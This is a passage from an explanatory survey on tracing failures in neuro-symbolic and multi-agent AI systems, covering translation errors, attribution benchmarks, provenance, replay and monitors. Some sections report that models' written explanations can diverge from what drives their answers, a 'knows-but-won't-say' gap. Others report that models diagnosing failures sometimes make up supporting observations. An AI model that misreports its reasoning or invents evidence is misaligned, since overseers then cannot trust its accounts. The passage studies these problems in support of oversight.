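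The building's owner has banned a visitor named Dana, who now arrives with an escort. A guard asks the system whether she may enter. The model passes the solver the reversed rule and the facts that Dana is a visitor and has an escort. The solver produces a valid one-step proof of the wrong answer, that she may enter.

What the solver can prove depends on how the model wrote the escort rule and whether it included both the rule that banned people may not enter and the fact that Dana is banned.

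| Rules the solver receives | Can it prove that Dana may enter? | Can it prove that she may not? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct escort rule | No | No |
| Reversed escort rule | Yes | No |
| Correct escort rule and the ban | No | Yes |
| Reversed escort rule and the ban | Yes | Yes |

When the solver has both the reversed rule and the ban, it can prove that Dana may enter and also that Dana may not. A system that checks only whether Dana may enter would miss this contradiction. A second call to check whether Dana may not enter would expose it. That check fails if the model left out the ban, a mistake of interpretation made before any translation.

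The correct escort rule can also lead to a wrong answer. The solver can't prove anything about Dana from this rule alone, so the model has to put "not proved" into words. If the model treats it as "no", as many databases do, the guard turns away Dana but also every other escorted visitor. If the model takes it to mean "no objection", the guard lets Dana in. The formula and the solver's result are both right, and the error occurs when the model interprets that result.

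To find the reversed rule, an engineer can look for situations that the two formulas treat differently. The only two are a visitor who may enter without an escort and an escorted visitor who may not enter. Someone who knows the building can then say whether an escorted visitor can ever be refused. The solver can find such situations if it has both formulas, but it normally has only the one the model wrote.

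Most guards would never notice the mistake, because the reversed rule gives the right answer for every escorted visitor the owner is happy to admit. As with reasoning shortcuts, a long run of correct answers doesn't rule out a wrong meaning.

### Formulas that fail to run and formulas that mean something else

Researchers have been connecting language models to solvers in this way for several years. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems from 2023, LINC and Logic-LM. LINC is the method tested in the robustness experiments discussed earlier, and Logic-LM adds a step in which the model refines its own translation.

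Some bad translations are easy to find. If the model leaves out a bracket or uses an undefined term, the solver stops with an error message that often identifies the line. The reversed escort rule produces no error message because it is a valid formula for a different policy.

Letting the model rewrite formulas until they run can turn visible errors into hidden ones. Suppose it translates 100 requests into formulas. Ten fail to run, and five run but have the wrong meaning. The model then uses the error messages to rewrite the ten until they all run, but three of them now have the wrong meaning. The share of formulas with the right meaning has risen from 85% to 92%, but the number that run with the wrong meaning has also risen, from five to eight. An engineer who relied on error messages to find failures would miss all eight.

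The accuracy of final answers doesn't distinguish these cases. A reversed formula can still produce a correct "yes", so LINC's stable accuracy in those experiments does not show that its translations were faithful. To measure faithfulness, researchers would need to report how many formulas ran and how many of those were logically equivalent to a formula written by a person.

Comparing two results for the same request catches some hidden errors but misses those that both results share, as in the CPUNeSy experiment. For example, if the model reverses the escort rule both times, the two answers agree.

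### Finding the decisive step in a log

When the record contains only one request and one formula, an engineer can read all of it. Systems that answer harder questions may make dozens of calls, and researchers have started to use language models to read the logs. Most of this work is on teams of language-model agents that browse the web, open files and run code. Many of these systems are not strictly neuro-symbolic, but tracing their failures also involves working out which component misread what.

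*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The tasks came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of real-world questions. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and the logs from those systems have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five agents, and can run to 130 steps.

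Each log has one label for the responsible agent and one for the decisive step. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and when several errors qualify, the decisive step is the earliest one. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. They divided up the logs, discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. Each label is a judgement about what a correction would have achieved, because the experts did not rerun the systems.

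Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o try to find the same agents and steps using three methods. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages results with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

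| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The paper reports best accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Both are correct averages of the published results, but they come from different methods. The 53.5% came from reading the whole log, a method that identified only 8.7% of the steps. The 14.2% came from reading the log one step at a time, and is barely better than the 11.6% for random guessing, averaged the same way. These averages also give the 58 long logs as much total weight as the 126 short ones.

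Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and for logs of 93 steps or more it was close to zero with every method. On the long logs, the method that reads everything at once still came within five steps of the labelled step in 43.1% of cases, which could save an engineer some reading. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often across the long logs. A few dozen diagnoses could therefore help a team decide which agent to improve, though the team shouldn't rely on any single one.

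### Turning the log into a graph

A log lists steps in the order they happened, but an error at step 16 may depend on something from step 3 and have nothing to do with step 15. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present CHIEF, a program that has a language model reconstruct these dependencies before it looks for the error:

1. It divides the run into subtasks, records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links each step to the earlier ones whose output it used.
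2. For each subtask, it writes down what success would have required. It then works backwards through the subtasks and marks the agents and steps that fell short.
3. For each marked step, it asks whether the error began there or arrived from an earlier step, and whether a later step put it right.

In one example, a search had to find something within a five-minute walk, and the failure appeared at step 19. The cause might be step 14, where the directing agent handled the constraint, or step 16, where the browsing agent ignored it. The graph is meant to help in such cases by linking each use of the constraint to its source.

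Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF on the Who&When logs, mainly with DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared it with several other methods, including FAMAS and GraphTracer. FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and compares the runs. GraphTracer is a smaller model trained specifically to find errors. In these tests, the methods had access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs |
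|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| GraphTracer | 74.9% | 28.6% | 76.6% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

CHIEF's lead over GraphTracer in step accuracy on the long logs amounts to less than one log. FAMAS did much better on these logs, but it used about 432,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per log, compared with CHIEF's 55,000. When CHIEF was not given the correct answer, its step accuracy stayed at 29.3% on the long logs and fell to 45.6% on the short ones.

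These results depended on the later checks as well as the graph. Adding the graph without those checks raised step accuracy on the long logs from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. The results also depended on the language model. Across six models, CHIEF's step accuracy on the short logs ranged from 32.5% to 52.0%.

CHIEF divided a run into subtasks with the help of worked examples from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same collections that supplied the failed tasks. Wang and colleagues removed the entry for the task under examination, but CHIEF still had comparable examples, which a company debugging its own agents may lack. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model can invent links in the graph, which would mislead the diagnosis.

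Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace errors forward as well as backward. Their program, EMFA, records where each error appears, changes or gets corrected. It searches separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action, since a loop may have no single piece of bad information to trace. It then picks at most four candidate errors, and a language model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, Liao and colleagues report step accuracies 3.45 percentage points above the previous best for long logs and 4.40 points above it for short ones. If they used all the logs, EMFA identified the correct step in two more long logs and five or six more short ones.

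*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step from its meaning and its place in the sequence, instead of having a language model write out a diagnosis. On Who&When, it took 79% less time than the fastest method based on language models and, according to Zhu, located the faulty steps more accurately.

Newer general-purpose models have also improved without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the best models at finding the labelled step were GPT-5.6 Terra in short logs (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 in long ones (39.3%). Claude Opus 5 was best at finding the responsible agent, with 66.7% in short logs and 82.1% in long ones. These percentages correspond to 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of Who&When, so they can't be ranked against the results for CHIEF or EMFA. They suggest that the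 2025 baseline understates what current models can do, although even the best models missed the labelled step in nearly half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. This makes a single rerun hard to interpret, but it also gives the engineer something to compare the failure with. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use such pairs:

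1. They run the same request up to eight times, until they have a success and a failure.
2. A language model splits both runs into small steps, matches those that do the same thing, and records which earlier steps each one depends on.
3. The program works backwards from the successful answer to a step that both runs share. It then tests the steps that follow in the failed run and have no match in the successful one.
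4. It replaces a suspect step and lets the model continue from there. If the run now succeeds, HPFA names that step as the cause. Otherwise, it goes further back.

They tested this on mathematics, programming and a privacy task, in which the model answered questions from text with personal details removed. Most of the runs came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the privacy task used GPT-4o. The mathematics runs involve one model reasoning in words, so they are not neuro-symbolic. The table shows how often repairing the suspected step led to success within five rounds. AgentDebug and AgenTracer are earlier methods that examine the failed run without comparing it to a successful one.

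| Task | AgentDebug | AgenTracer | HPFA without dependencies | HPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 30.9% | 27.3% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 37.6% | 46.2% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| Privacy (CoQA) | 20.4% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 53.7% |
| Programming (KodCode) | 16.8% | 11.5% | 34.8% | 53.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 5.8% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 23.0% |

Much of the gain comes from having a successful run for comparison. Recording the dependencies helped on every task except school arithmetic, which had the shortest runs, averaging about eight steps.

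Unlike the Who&When scores, these percentages measure how often the repaired run succeeds, with no labels for the right step. Some repairs may have succeeded by luck, because every request in the test had already succeeded at least once. If a model solves a problem one time in four, five fresh attempts will include at least one success 76% of the time, even if nothing is repaired. All the methods had the same number of rounds, so luck doesn't explain HPFA's lead, but it could raise every figure in the table.

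Zhu and colleagues also dropped every request for which all the runs failed or all succeeded, so the method can't trace failures that occur in every run. For example, if a model reverses the escort rule every time it translates the rule, there is no successful run to compare with.

A small model trained on the repaired failures can find errors without a successful run. On 83 MATH500 problems that Qwen3-8B had got wrong, one repair attempt guided by this model fixed 19.3%, a modest improvement over the 11.9% fixed when Qwen3-8B looked for its own mistake.

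### Logs that leave out the inputs

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In Dana's case, such a log might show the reversed formula but not the text the model translated. An engineer then couldn't tell whether the model had reversed the rule or had received it already reversed from another agent.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the benchmark with jointly agreed labels, estimates that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. Its collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full records of what each component received, which tools it called, and how the system was set up. The paper also measured how withholding some of these records affected a language model that could search them.

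| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Missing information had a much larger effect on finding the step than on finding the agent. Even with the full record, the model missed the labelled step in about 70% of failures. In another test, letting the model also rerun the system from a suspected step and see what changed raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a smaller gain than the full record had given.

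One of the three systems in TraceElephant, SWE-Agent, is a single language model that repairs software by calling tools, so it is closer to the systems in this section than the agent teams are. Its results were similar, with 29.6% of steps found from the record and 34.1% with reruns, a difference of only two cases among 44 SWE-Agent failures.

### When more than one step is the right answer

All these accuracies depend on the labels being correct, and experts often disagree about them. In TraceElephant's first round of labelling, before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Who&When, the three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

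In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the other 56.1%. Experts might disagree, for example, if one expected the agents to search the web first and so counted writing code as an error, while another accepted it. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may also be about how bad a step has to be before it counts.

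The paper then had language models diagnose each log three times and ranked the steps by how often a model named them. It compared this ranking with one based on the experts' votes, using a score that gives most credit for putting the widely agreed steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on the longer logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies usually raised the score a little more.

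The paper concludes that models seemed bad at this task only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. That explains part of the difference, since a model can lose points on Who&When for naming a step that a reasonable expert would also have named. But a ranking score is less strict than a test of one exact step, so a higher number doesn't by itself show greater ability. The score of 0.44 also leaves room for many errors on long logs.

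Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 6. Under the Who&When rule, step 4 is decisive because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Under TraceElephant's rule, step 6 is decisive because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the mistake. A method that names step 4 would therefore be scored as correct on Who&When but wrong on TraceElephant.

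Failures are also harder to trace when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong visitor at step 3 and reverses the escort rule at step 5, and either mistake is enough to produce a wrong answer. As with the navigation agents in CanTest, a test that corrects only one error at a time would identify neither as decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that once an error is corrected, the later steps are corrected too. They would therefore label step 3 as decisive, even though correcting it alone would not have saved the run. Their rule always identifies a step, but an engineer who repairs only that step may see the same failure again.

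Some failures may contain no wrong step. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* considers agents that must not help anyone produce weapons. A user might collect the necessary information over several conversations, each of which looks harmless. The language model could recognise the dangerous combination but receives only the current conversation. The memory system stores all the conversations but can't interpret them together. The paper argues that the system can therefore behave unsafely while each component works correctly. An expert asked to label the decisive step in such a log would have to choose a response that was acceptable on its own.

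### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many logs include the model's own explanation of its actions. In Dana's case, the model might write, "Dana has an escort, as the rule requires, so she may enter." This explanation would fit equally well whether the model had misread the rule and then followed the solver's result, or had arrived at "yes" as soon as it read the word "escort", without using that result.

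An engineer can test this by replacing the solver's result with "Dana may not enter" and letting the model continue. If the model still answers "yes", the answer did not depend on the solver, regardless of the explanation. The model's output varies, so the engineer should repeat the test several times. The recorded tool calls are better evidence than the explanation because they at least show what the model sent to the solver and what came back.

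Zheng and colleagues found a related gap between what models output and what their internal states contain. They gave failed Who&When logs to seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the numbers each model computed internally as it processed the logs. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the decisive step from those numbers. They also tested a method they call grafting, which strengthens the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the decisive step and the parts that produce the answer. The table gives step accuracy on the short logs for four of the models.

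| Model | Best written answer | Probe | Written answer after grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Zheng and colleagues describe this as a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. "Knows" may be too strong, because the probe was trained on other labelled logs and could have learned where in a log experts tend to place the error. StepFinder deliberately uses position to locate errors. The grafting results are harder to explain this way because grafting changed the model's own written answer, although Zheng and colleagues also used labelled logs to choose which parts to connect. The experiment covered short answers from small models, so it is only indirect evidence about the long explanations that larger models write. But if a model's answer can leave out information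 the model has processed, its explanation can too.

A model's explanation can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, GPT-5.1 compared the models' reasons for blaming a step with the experts' reasons, and all but the smallest model scored between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10. These scores suggest the reasons would be useful to a person reading the log, but they don't establish that those reasons led the model to choose the step.

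Luo and colleagues found that when language models had to find the cause of a problem from incomplete information, they sometimes made up observations to support a favoured explanation, returned to explanations they had already ruled out, kept following a wrong lead, or stopped at a symptom without reaching its cause. An engineer who asks a language model to explain a failed run could get a diagnosis with any of these errors.

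Luo and colleagues' own system, which they describe as neuro-symbolic, keeps possible causes and evidence in an explicit graph. A symbolic controller decides when to investigate a cause further and when to backtrack. They report that this made all four problems significantly less common and gave better results than the other methods on two real-world datasets. The graph also makes an invented observation easier to catch, because an engineer can check each piece of evidence against the tool call that should have produced it. This check is still necessary because a language model writes the entries.

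## Which design practices make failures easier to trace?

Engineers decide what a system will record before anyone has to investigate a failure. In the TraceElephant tests, a language model found the step that caused the failure much less often when the components' inputs were missing from the log. Researchers have measured few other design practices this directly. The case for most of them rests on sensible arguments, small demonstrations or experience with ordinary software.

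### Interfaces that state what each value means

When a network outputs "red light: 0.9", the inference layer receives only a name and a number. The people who wrote the rule that uses this output had to assume the rest, such as which lamp the name refers to and how old the image may be. If one of these assumptions is wrong, an investigator can't tell whether the network or the rule is at fault, because nobody wrote down what the output was supposed to mean.

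*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, proposes a written contract for each connection between a neural and a symbolic component. It would cover the vocabulary of objects, coordinate systems, units, the time a value refers to, its confidence, its origin, and what to do with unknown or ambiguous observations. For the car, part of the contract for "red light" might look like this:

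| Entry | What it states | Mistake it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The lamp for the car's own lane is red | The network reports the next lane's lamp |
| Permitted values | A probability from 0 to 1, or "unknown" | A new network sends 90 instead of 0.9 |
| Age | The image is at most 0.2 seconds old | The camera has frozen |
| Confidence | About 90% of lamps scored near 0.9 are red | The network is overconfident |
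| Origin | Camera 2, network version 12 | Somebody installed the wrong network |

Each time a value crosses the interface, a program can check whether it is permitted, how old it is and where it came from. Checking confidence requires many images with known answers, and checking meaning requires a person or an independent source. Marra and colleagues similarly note that forcing a network's output to lie between 0 and 1 makes it a valid probability value but does not guarantee that the calculation behind it is valid.

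Units need stating because a wrong unit often produces a believable number. A speed of 40 is plausible in both miles and kilometres per hour. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a program that reads 40 mph as 40 km/h underestimates the distance by a factor of 2.6.

The "unknown" value matters when the network can't see the lamp. If it has to output a probability of red, it may give 0.05, which the rule treats as good evidence that the light isn't red. Uber's system made a similar mistake when it treated every object labelled "other" as stationary.

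Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose building such contracts into the architecture as "symbolic seams". A seam is a checkpoint between two components. They define it as

φ : T_in × C⁽ᵛ⁾ → T_out × Status × Trace

T_in and T_out are the types of object permitted on either side of the seam, and C⁽ᵛ⁾ is version v of the seam's constraints. The seam checks each incoming object against these constraints and returns an object for the next component, a status such as "passed", and a trace containing the version number and the evidence for the status.

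Their example is an office assistant that starts workflows, some of which need approval. If the approval rules are scattered through the assistant's prompts, changing a policy means editing those prompts, which may also change other behavior. If a seam separates the rules from the prompts, staff can issue a new version of the constraints, test it against earlier objects and decisions, and return to the old version if the new one causes problems. An investigator can also look up which version applied to a particular request.

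Schuler and colleagues also expect seams to limit the effects of change, so that engineers replacing a component need to retest only that component and the contracts next to it. The earlier example of the night-time rule suggests this is optimistic. The retrained network's scores were all valid, so a contract would have revealed the outdated rule only if it stated that the rule depended on the old network's high scores. Schuler and colleagues allow contracts to describe the distribution of a component's outputs, but they list doing so in a checkable way as an open problem.

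They have not tested seams. They suggest comparing designs by how far a change spreads, how much work it takes to revalidate the system, and how often contracts break.

### Provenance that links a conclusion to its facts

Provenance lets an investigator work backwards from a result to the inputs, facts and rules behind it. Guo and colleagues cite Titian, a data-processing tool that can identify which input record caused a particular error. In a hybrid system, provenance must also account for facts that are only probable.

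The language in *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) builds tracing into the calculation by attaching a tag to every fact and defining how "and", "or" and "not" combine the tags. In the top-k proofs setting, a tag is a list of proofs, and each proof is a set of facts that together support the conclusion.

Suppose the car must stop for a pedestrian, and must also stop for a red light that applies to its lane. The networks supply three facts:

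- p, a pedestrian is in the road: 0.2
- r, the light is red: 0.9
- m, the light applies to this lane: 0.8

Scallop then derives "stop" as follows:

1. Each fact starts with a tag that contains only itself: {p}, {r} and {m}.
2. The traffic-light rule needs both r and m, so "and" merges their tags into the proof {r, m}, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
3. The pedestrian rule contributes the proof {p}, with probability 0.2.
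4. "Or" puts both proofs in the tag for "stop".
5. The probability that at least one proof holds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.776.

Scallop also calculates how strongly the result depends on each fact, which it needs for training. The values are 0.28 for p, 0.64 for r and 0.72 for m. A small error in the lane fact would therefore affect the result more than an equal error in the colour of the light.

If the car wrongly goes, one proof is that there is no pedestrian and no red light, and the other is that there is no pedestrian and the light is for another lane. As with the formal explanations described earlier, the proofs don't show which of these claims is false.

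Top-k saves time by keeping only the k most probable proofs, but the choice of k can change what the car does. In the earlier image, with 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for a red light, keeping both proofs under the original rule gives "stop" a probability of 0.64, and the car stops. With k = 1, Scallop drops one proof, the probability falls to 0.4, and the car goes. The record would also contain only one of the two reasons to stop, so an investigator needs to know k. Li and colleagues used k = 1 for a maze game and usually recommend 3. Higher values take longer. When they trained a system to add four handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 77 seconds with k = 3 and 4,329 seconds with k = 10.

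These proofs list facts but not the versions of the rules or network used. Scallop treats a rule with its own probability as if it had an extra fact among its conditions, so an engineer could make rules appear in the proofs by giving them probabilities. The engineer would also have to record the network's version with each fact it produced.

To debug their system, Li and colleagues checked the intermediate facts by hand and found that most errors came from the networks. On the CLUTRR family stories, the language model extracted only 84.69% of the relationships correctly. The check located the errors but didn't show whether the network was too weak or the rest of the system had given it too little guidance in training. They also didn't measure whether provenance helps people find faults faster or more reliably.

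A robotics system described in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) keeps a more specialised record. When a task fails, it stores the unmet condition, the objects involved, the chosen response, and the result of a check. According to the paper, this depends on a vocabulary fixed in advance. The robot therefore can't record a failed condition that the vocabulary doesn't include.

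### Replay with everything else held fixed

Replay means running the recorded input through the same system again. If the failure recurs, the engineer can change one score, rule or setting and see whether the failure disappears. Replay requires the original input, the exact versions of the network, rules and supporting software, all the settings, and the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices).

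Even then, results can differ slightly between runs. Computers round decimals, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. Most programming languages give 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This rarely matters, but it can change the system's action when a probability is almost exactly at a threshold.

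Rerunning a request may also give different results when a language model calls tools, because the tools' answers may have changed. If the building's owner in the earlier example lifts Dana's ban on Tuesday, an engineer who reruns Monday's request gets a different answer from the database. The engineer needs a record of the tools' original answers. If a company rents its language model from a supplier, the supplier may also have withdrawn the old version.

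Replay is harder when the system's actions affect what it sees next. If a self-driving car failed to brake, an engineer can feed its recorded images to the corrected software up to the moment that software brakes. After that, the images show the view from a car that kept moving, so the engineer needs a simulator, which relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

Fixing the seed reproduces a particular failure but doesn't show how common it is. An agent that fails with the recorded seed might succeed with 97 of 100 others. An engineer should use the original seed to study the failure and different seeds to test a repair.

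The evidence that replay improves tracing is limited. Reruns helped only slightly in the TraceElephant tests, and some of CanTest's corrections didn't work a second time.

### Monitors at the boundaries

A monitor checks values while the system runs, so an investigator can see when something unusual first passed from one component to another. The checks can be very simple, such as Li and colleagues' suggestion to require that a maze contain no more than one goal. If the network detects two goals, at least one detection is wrong, and the program can record the error before it plans a route. The check does not catch a single goal detected in the wrong place.

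*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes preliminary experiments with other monitors, which learn to predict failures from AI agents' logs without changing the agents. They reduce each log to a sequence of event types associated with failure, then estimate whether the run will fail. Some are neural networks, and others are simple state diagrams that an auditor can read. The trained monitors did much better than random guessing or a language model given no examples, and they raised alarms early enough for someone to intervene. Their predictions are useful to an operator but don't identify the component at fault.

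A monitor can also block or replace an unsafe action, which Marra and colleagues call shielding. They point out that shielding's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. If a shield uses the same "red light" score as the rule to decide whether the car may go, both will miss a red light when that score is wrong.

Shields can also make tracing harder if engineers log only the final action. Suppose the network proposes "go" at a red light and the shield changes it to "stop". The log would show only that the car stopped correctly, and nobody would learn about the network's error until the shield failed to catch a similar one. The log should include both the proposed and the permitted action.

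### Gilpin's accountability layers

An ordinary monitor checks one boundary at a time, but the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin has worked on comparing the judgements of several monitors. *Reasonableness Monitors*, a short early proposal by Gilpin, proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain its neighbours' behaviour in terms of their shared goal. A missing explanation would be evidence that a part or the communication between parts had failed.

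Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, turned this into a program for cars:

1. It translates each subsystem's output into short symbolic statements, such as "object 4, moving, true". Camera labels, laser measurements and brake logs can then be compared in one language.
2. A separate monitor for each subsystem applies commonsense rules to the statements, judges whether they are reasonable, and gives its reasons.
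3. If the judgements conflict, a program called the synthesizer arranges the reasons in a tree and tests them against a ranked list of goals, with passenger safety at the top. It then decides which subsystem's output to discount.

Gilpin tested this on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The camera system's labels alternated between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object", and its monitor flagged them as unreasonable because one object can't be all three. The lidar monitor classified the detection of a large object moving nearby as reasonable. The steering and braking monitor classified the car's fast, straight driving as reasonable too. The synthesizer discounted the labels, relied on the lidar, and recommended slowing down and veering.

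This shows how the method handles a conflict, but it is weak evidence that the method would have found what went wrong in Tempe. Gilpin supplied the alternating labels and adjusted the lidar data by hand, because the simulator could not show a person pushing a bicycle. The simulation also left out Uber's rule that erased an object's earlier positions when its label changed, so the method could not have found that rule.

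A second test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Gilpin mislabelled or resized about half the objects in each snapshot, and the program had to detect these changes among 18,538 labelled objects. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| How the program handled the monitors' reports | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
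| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Apply the passenger-safety goal | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Comparing the explanations clearly helped. But the monitors had the expected size of each kind of object, so the test favored them. The false alarms would also be a bigger problem on the road. Only about half the objects were unchanged, so false alarms on 4.8% of all objects mean the program flagged nearly 10% of the correct ones. If that rate held in a car whose perception system got 1% of objects wrong, only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

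In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) names the approach and distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An internal explanation supports one subsystem's behaviour with symbolic reasons that other subsystems can use. A system-wide explanation combines these reasons into a mostly causal account for a person. Further layers might let people annotate an explanation or add a measure of confidence. Gilpin also wants wrong explanations to be correctable. The paper is a research plan and reports no new results.

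### Independent checks of what a concept means

All these practices can fail if a concept has the wrong meaning. For example, a contract, a proof and a monitor may all rely on "red light" meaning a lamp when the network applies that label to pedestrians. Changes to training can make such mismatches less likely, but engineers still need to check the learned concepts against evidence that didn't come from the rules.

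In a simple example from Marra and colleagues, a network classifies three images of digits, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by labeling every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, but anyone who compared a few images with their labels would notice the problem.

Street scenes need a more careful choice of images. If every test image with a pedestrian also has a red light, the engineer can't discover that the network has swapped the names, so the test must include images of each without the other. If the network gets 300 randomly chosen images of this kind right, the engineer can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar images is below 1%. Retraining can change what the network has learned, so the engineer has to repeat the test for every new version.

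The check also has to be independent. Using another model to label the images takes little work, but Marra and colleagues warn that concepts built with pretrained models can inherit those models' errors. A junction's signal log is better evidence of a traffic light's state because it doesn't depend on image recognition. Comparing concepts with known labels has exposed serious problems on benchmarks, but it is less clear how well routine checks of this kind would work for cars on the road.

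### The minimum record for one wrong "go"

Suppose the car drives through a red light on an empty road. The approved rules, version 8, require a stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Version 7 mentioned only pedestrians. The approved threshold is 0.5. This record would separate three possible causes:

| Recorded item | Perception error | Stale rule | Threshold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and time | Red lamp visible | Red lamp visible | Red lamp visible |
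| Network version | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Pedestrian, red light | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Rule version in use | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Probability of "stop" | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Threshold in use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Action | Go | Go | Go |

The engineer also needs a separately stored list of the approved versions and settings to recognize that version 7 or a threshold of 0.95 is wrong.

With this record, the engineer can test each cause by recalculating the result. Raising "red light" to 0.9 in the first case gives 0.92, and the car stops. Applying version 8 in the second case also gives 0.92. In the third, restoring the threshold to 0.5 is enough to make the car stop.

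Storing the probability of "stop" is useful even though the engineer can calculate it from the scores and the rules. It takes only a few bytes, and a mismatch between the stored and calculated values would reveal a fault in the inference layer. Recording a digital fingerprint of the rule file is safer than recording a version number typed by hand, because people sometimes edit a file without changing its number.

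An explanation written by a separate model is a poor substitute for these values. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers a car that runs a red light. An explanation that correctly describes the light as red can lead engineers to a perception fault, but one that wrongly describes it as having turned green hides the fault. *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports smaller mistakes of this kind in the system it presents. When both a pedestrian and a red light were reasons to stop, the system sometimes named only the light. In 1% of samples, it gave a reason that wasn't there, such as traffic on an empty road.

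### What this record still cannot settle

The record shows that the network gave a visible red lamp a score of 0.1, but not why. The training images might have included too few lamps of that type, or the network might have relied on something else in the scene. The record also doesn't show why the car was using version 7. An update may have failed, or a manager may have postponed it. To find out which, the investigator needs the company's software installation records.

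Two faults can also occur together. If the car uses version 7 and the network gives the red light 0.1, the car stops only if both are corrected, and the record isn't enough to determine how to divide the blame between them.

Sometimes even the colour of the light is uncertain. If glare has washed out the lamp in the image, the investigator has to rely on the junction's signal log. If that log shows the light turning red 0.3 seconds before the car took the image, but the two clocks might differ by half a second, the light may still have been amber.

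An investigator also can't detect a reasoning shortcut or a missing concept from a single record. Someone who reads "red light: 0.9" beside an image of a red lamp has no reason to suspect that the network gives the same score to pedestrians.

### Costs and new faults

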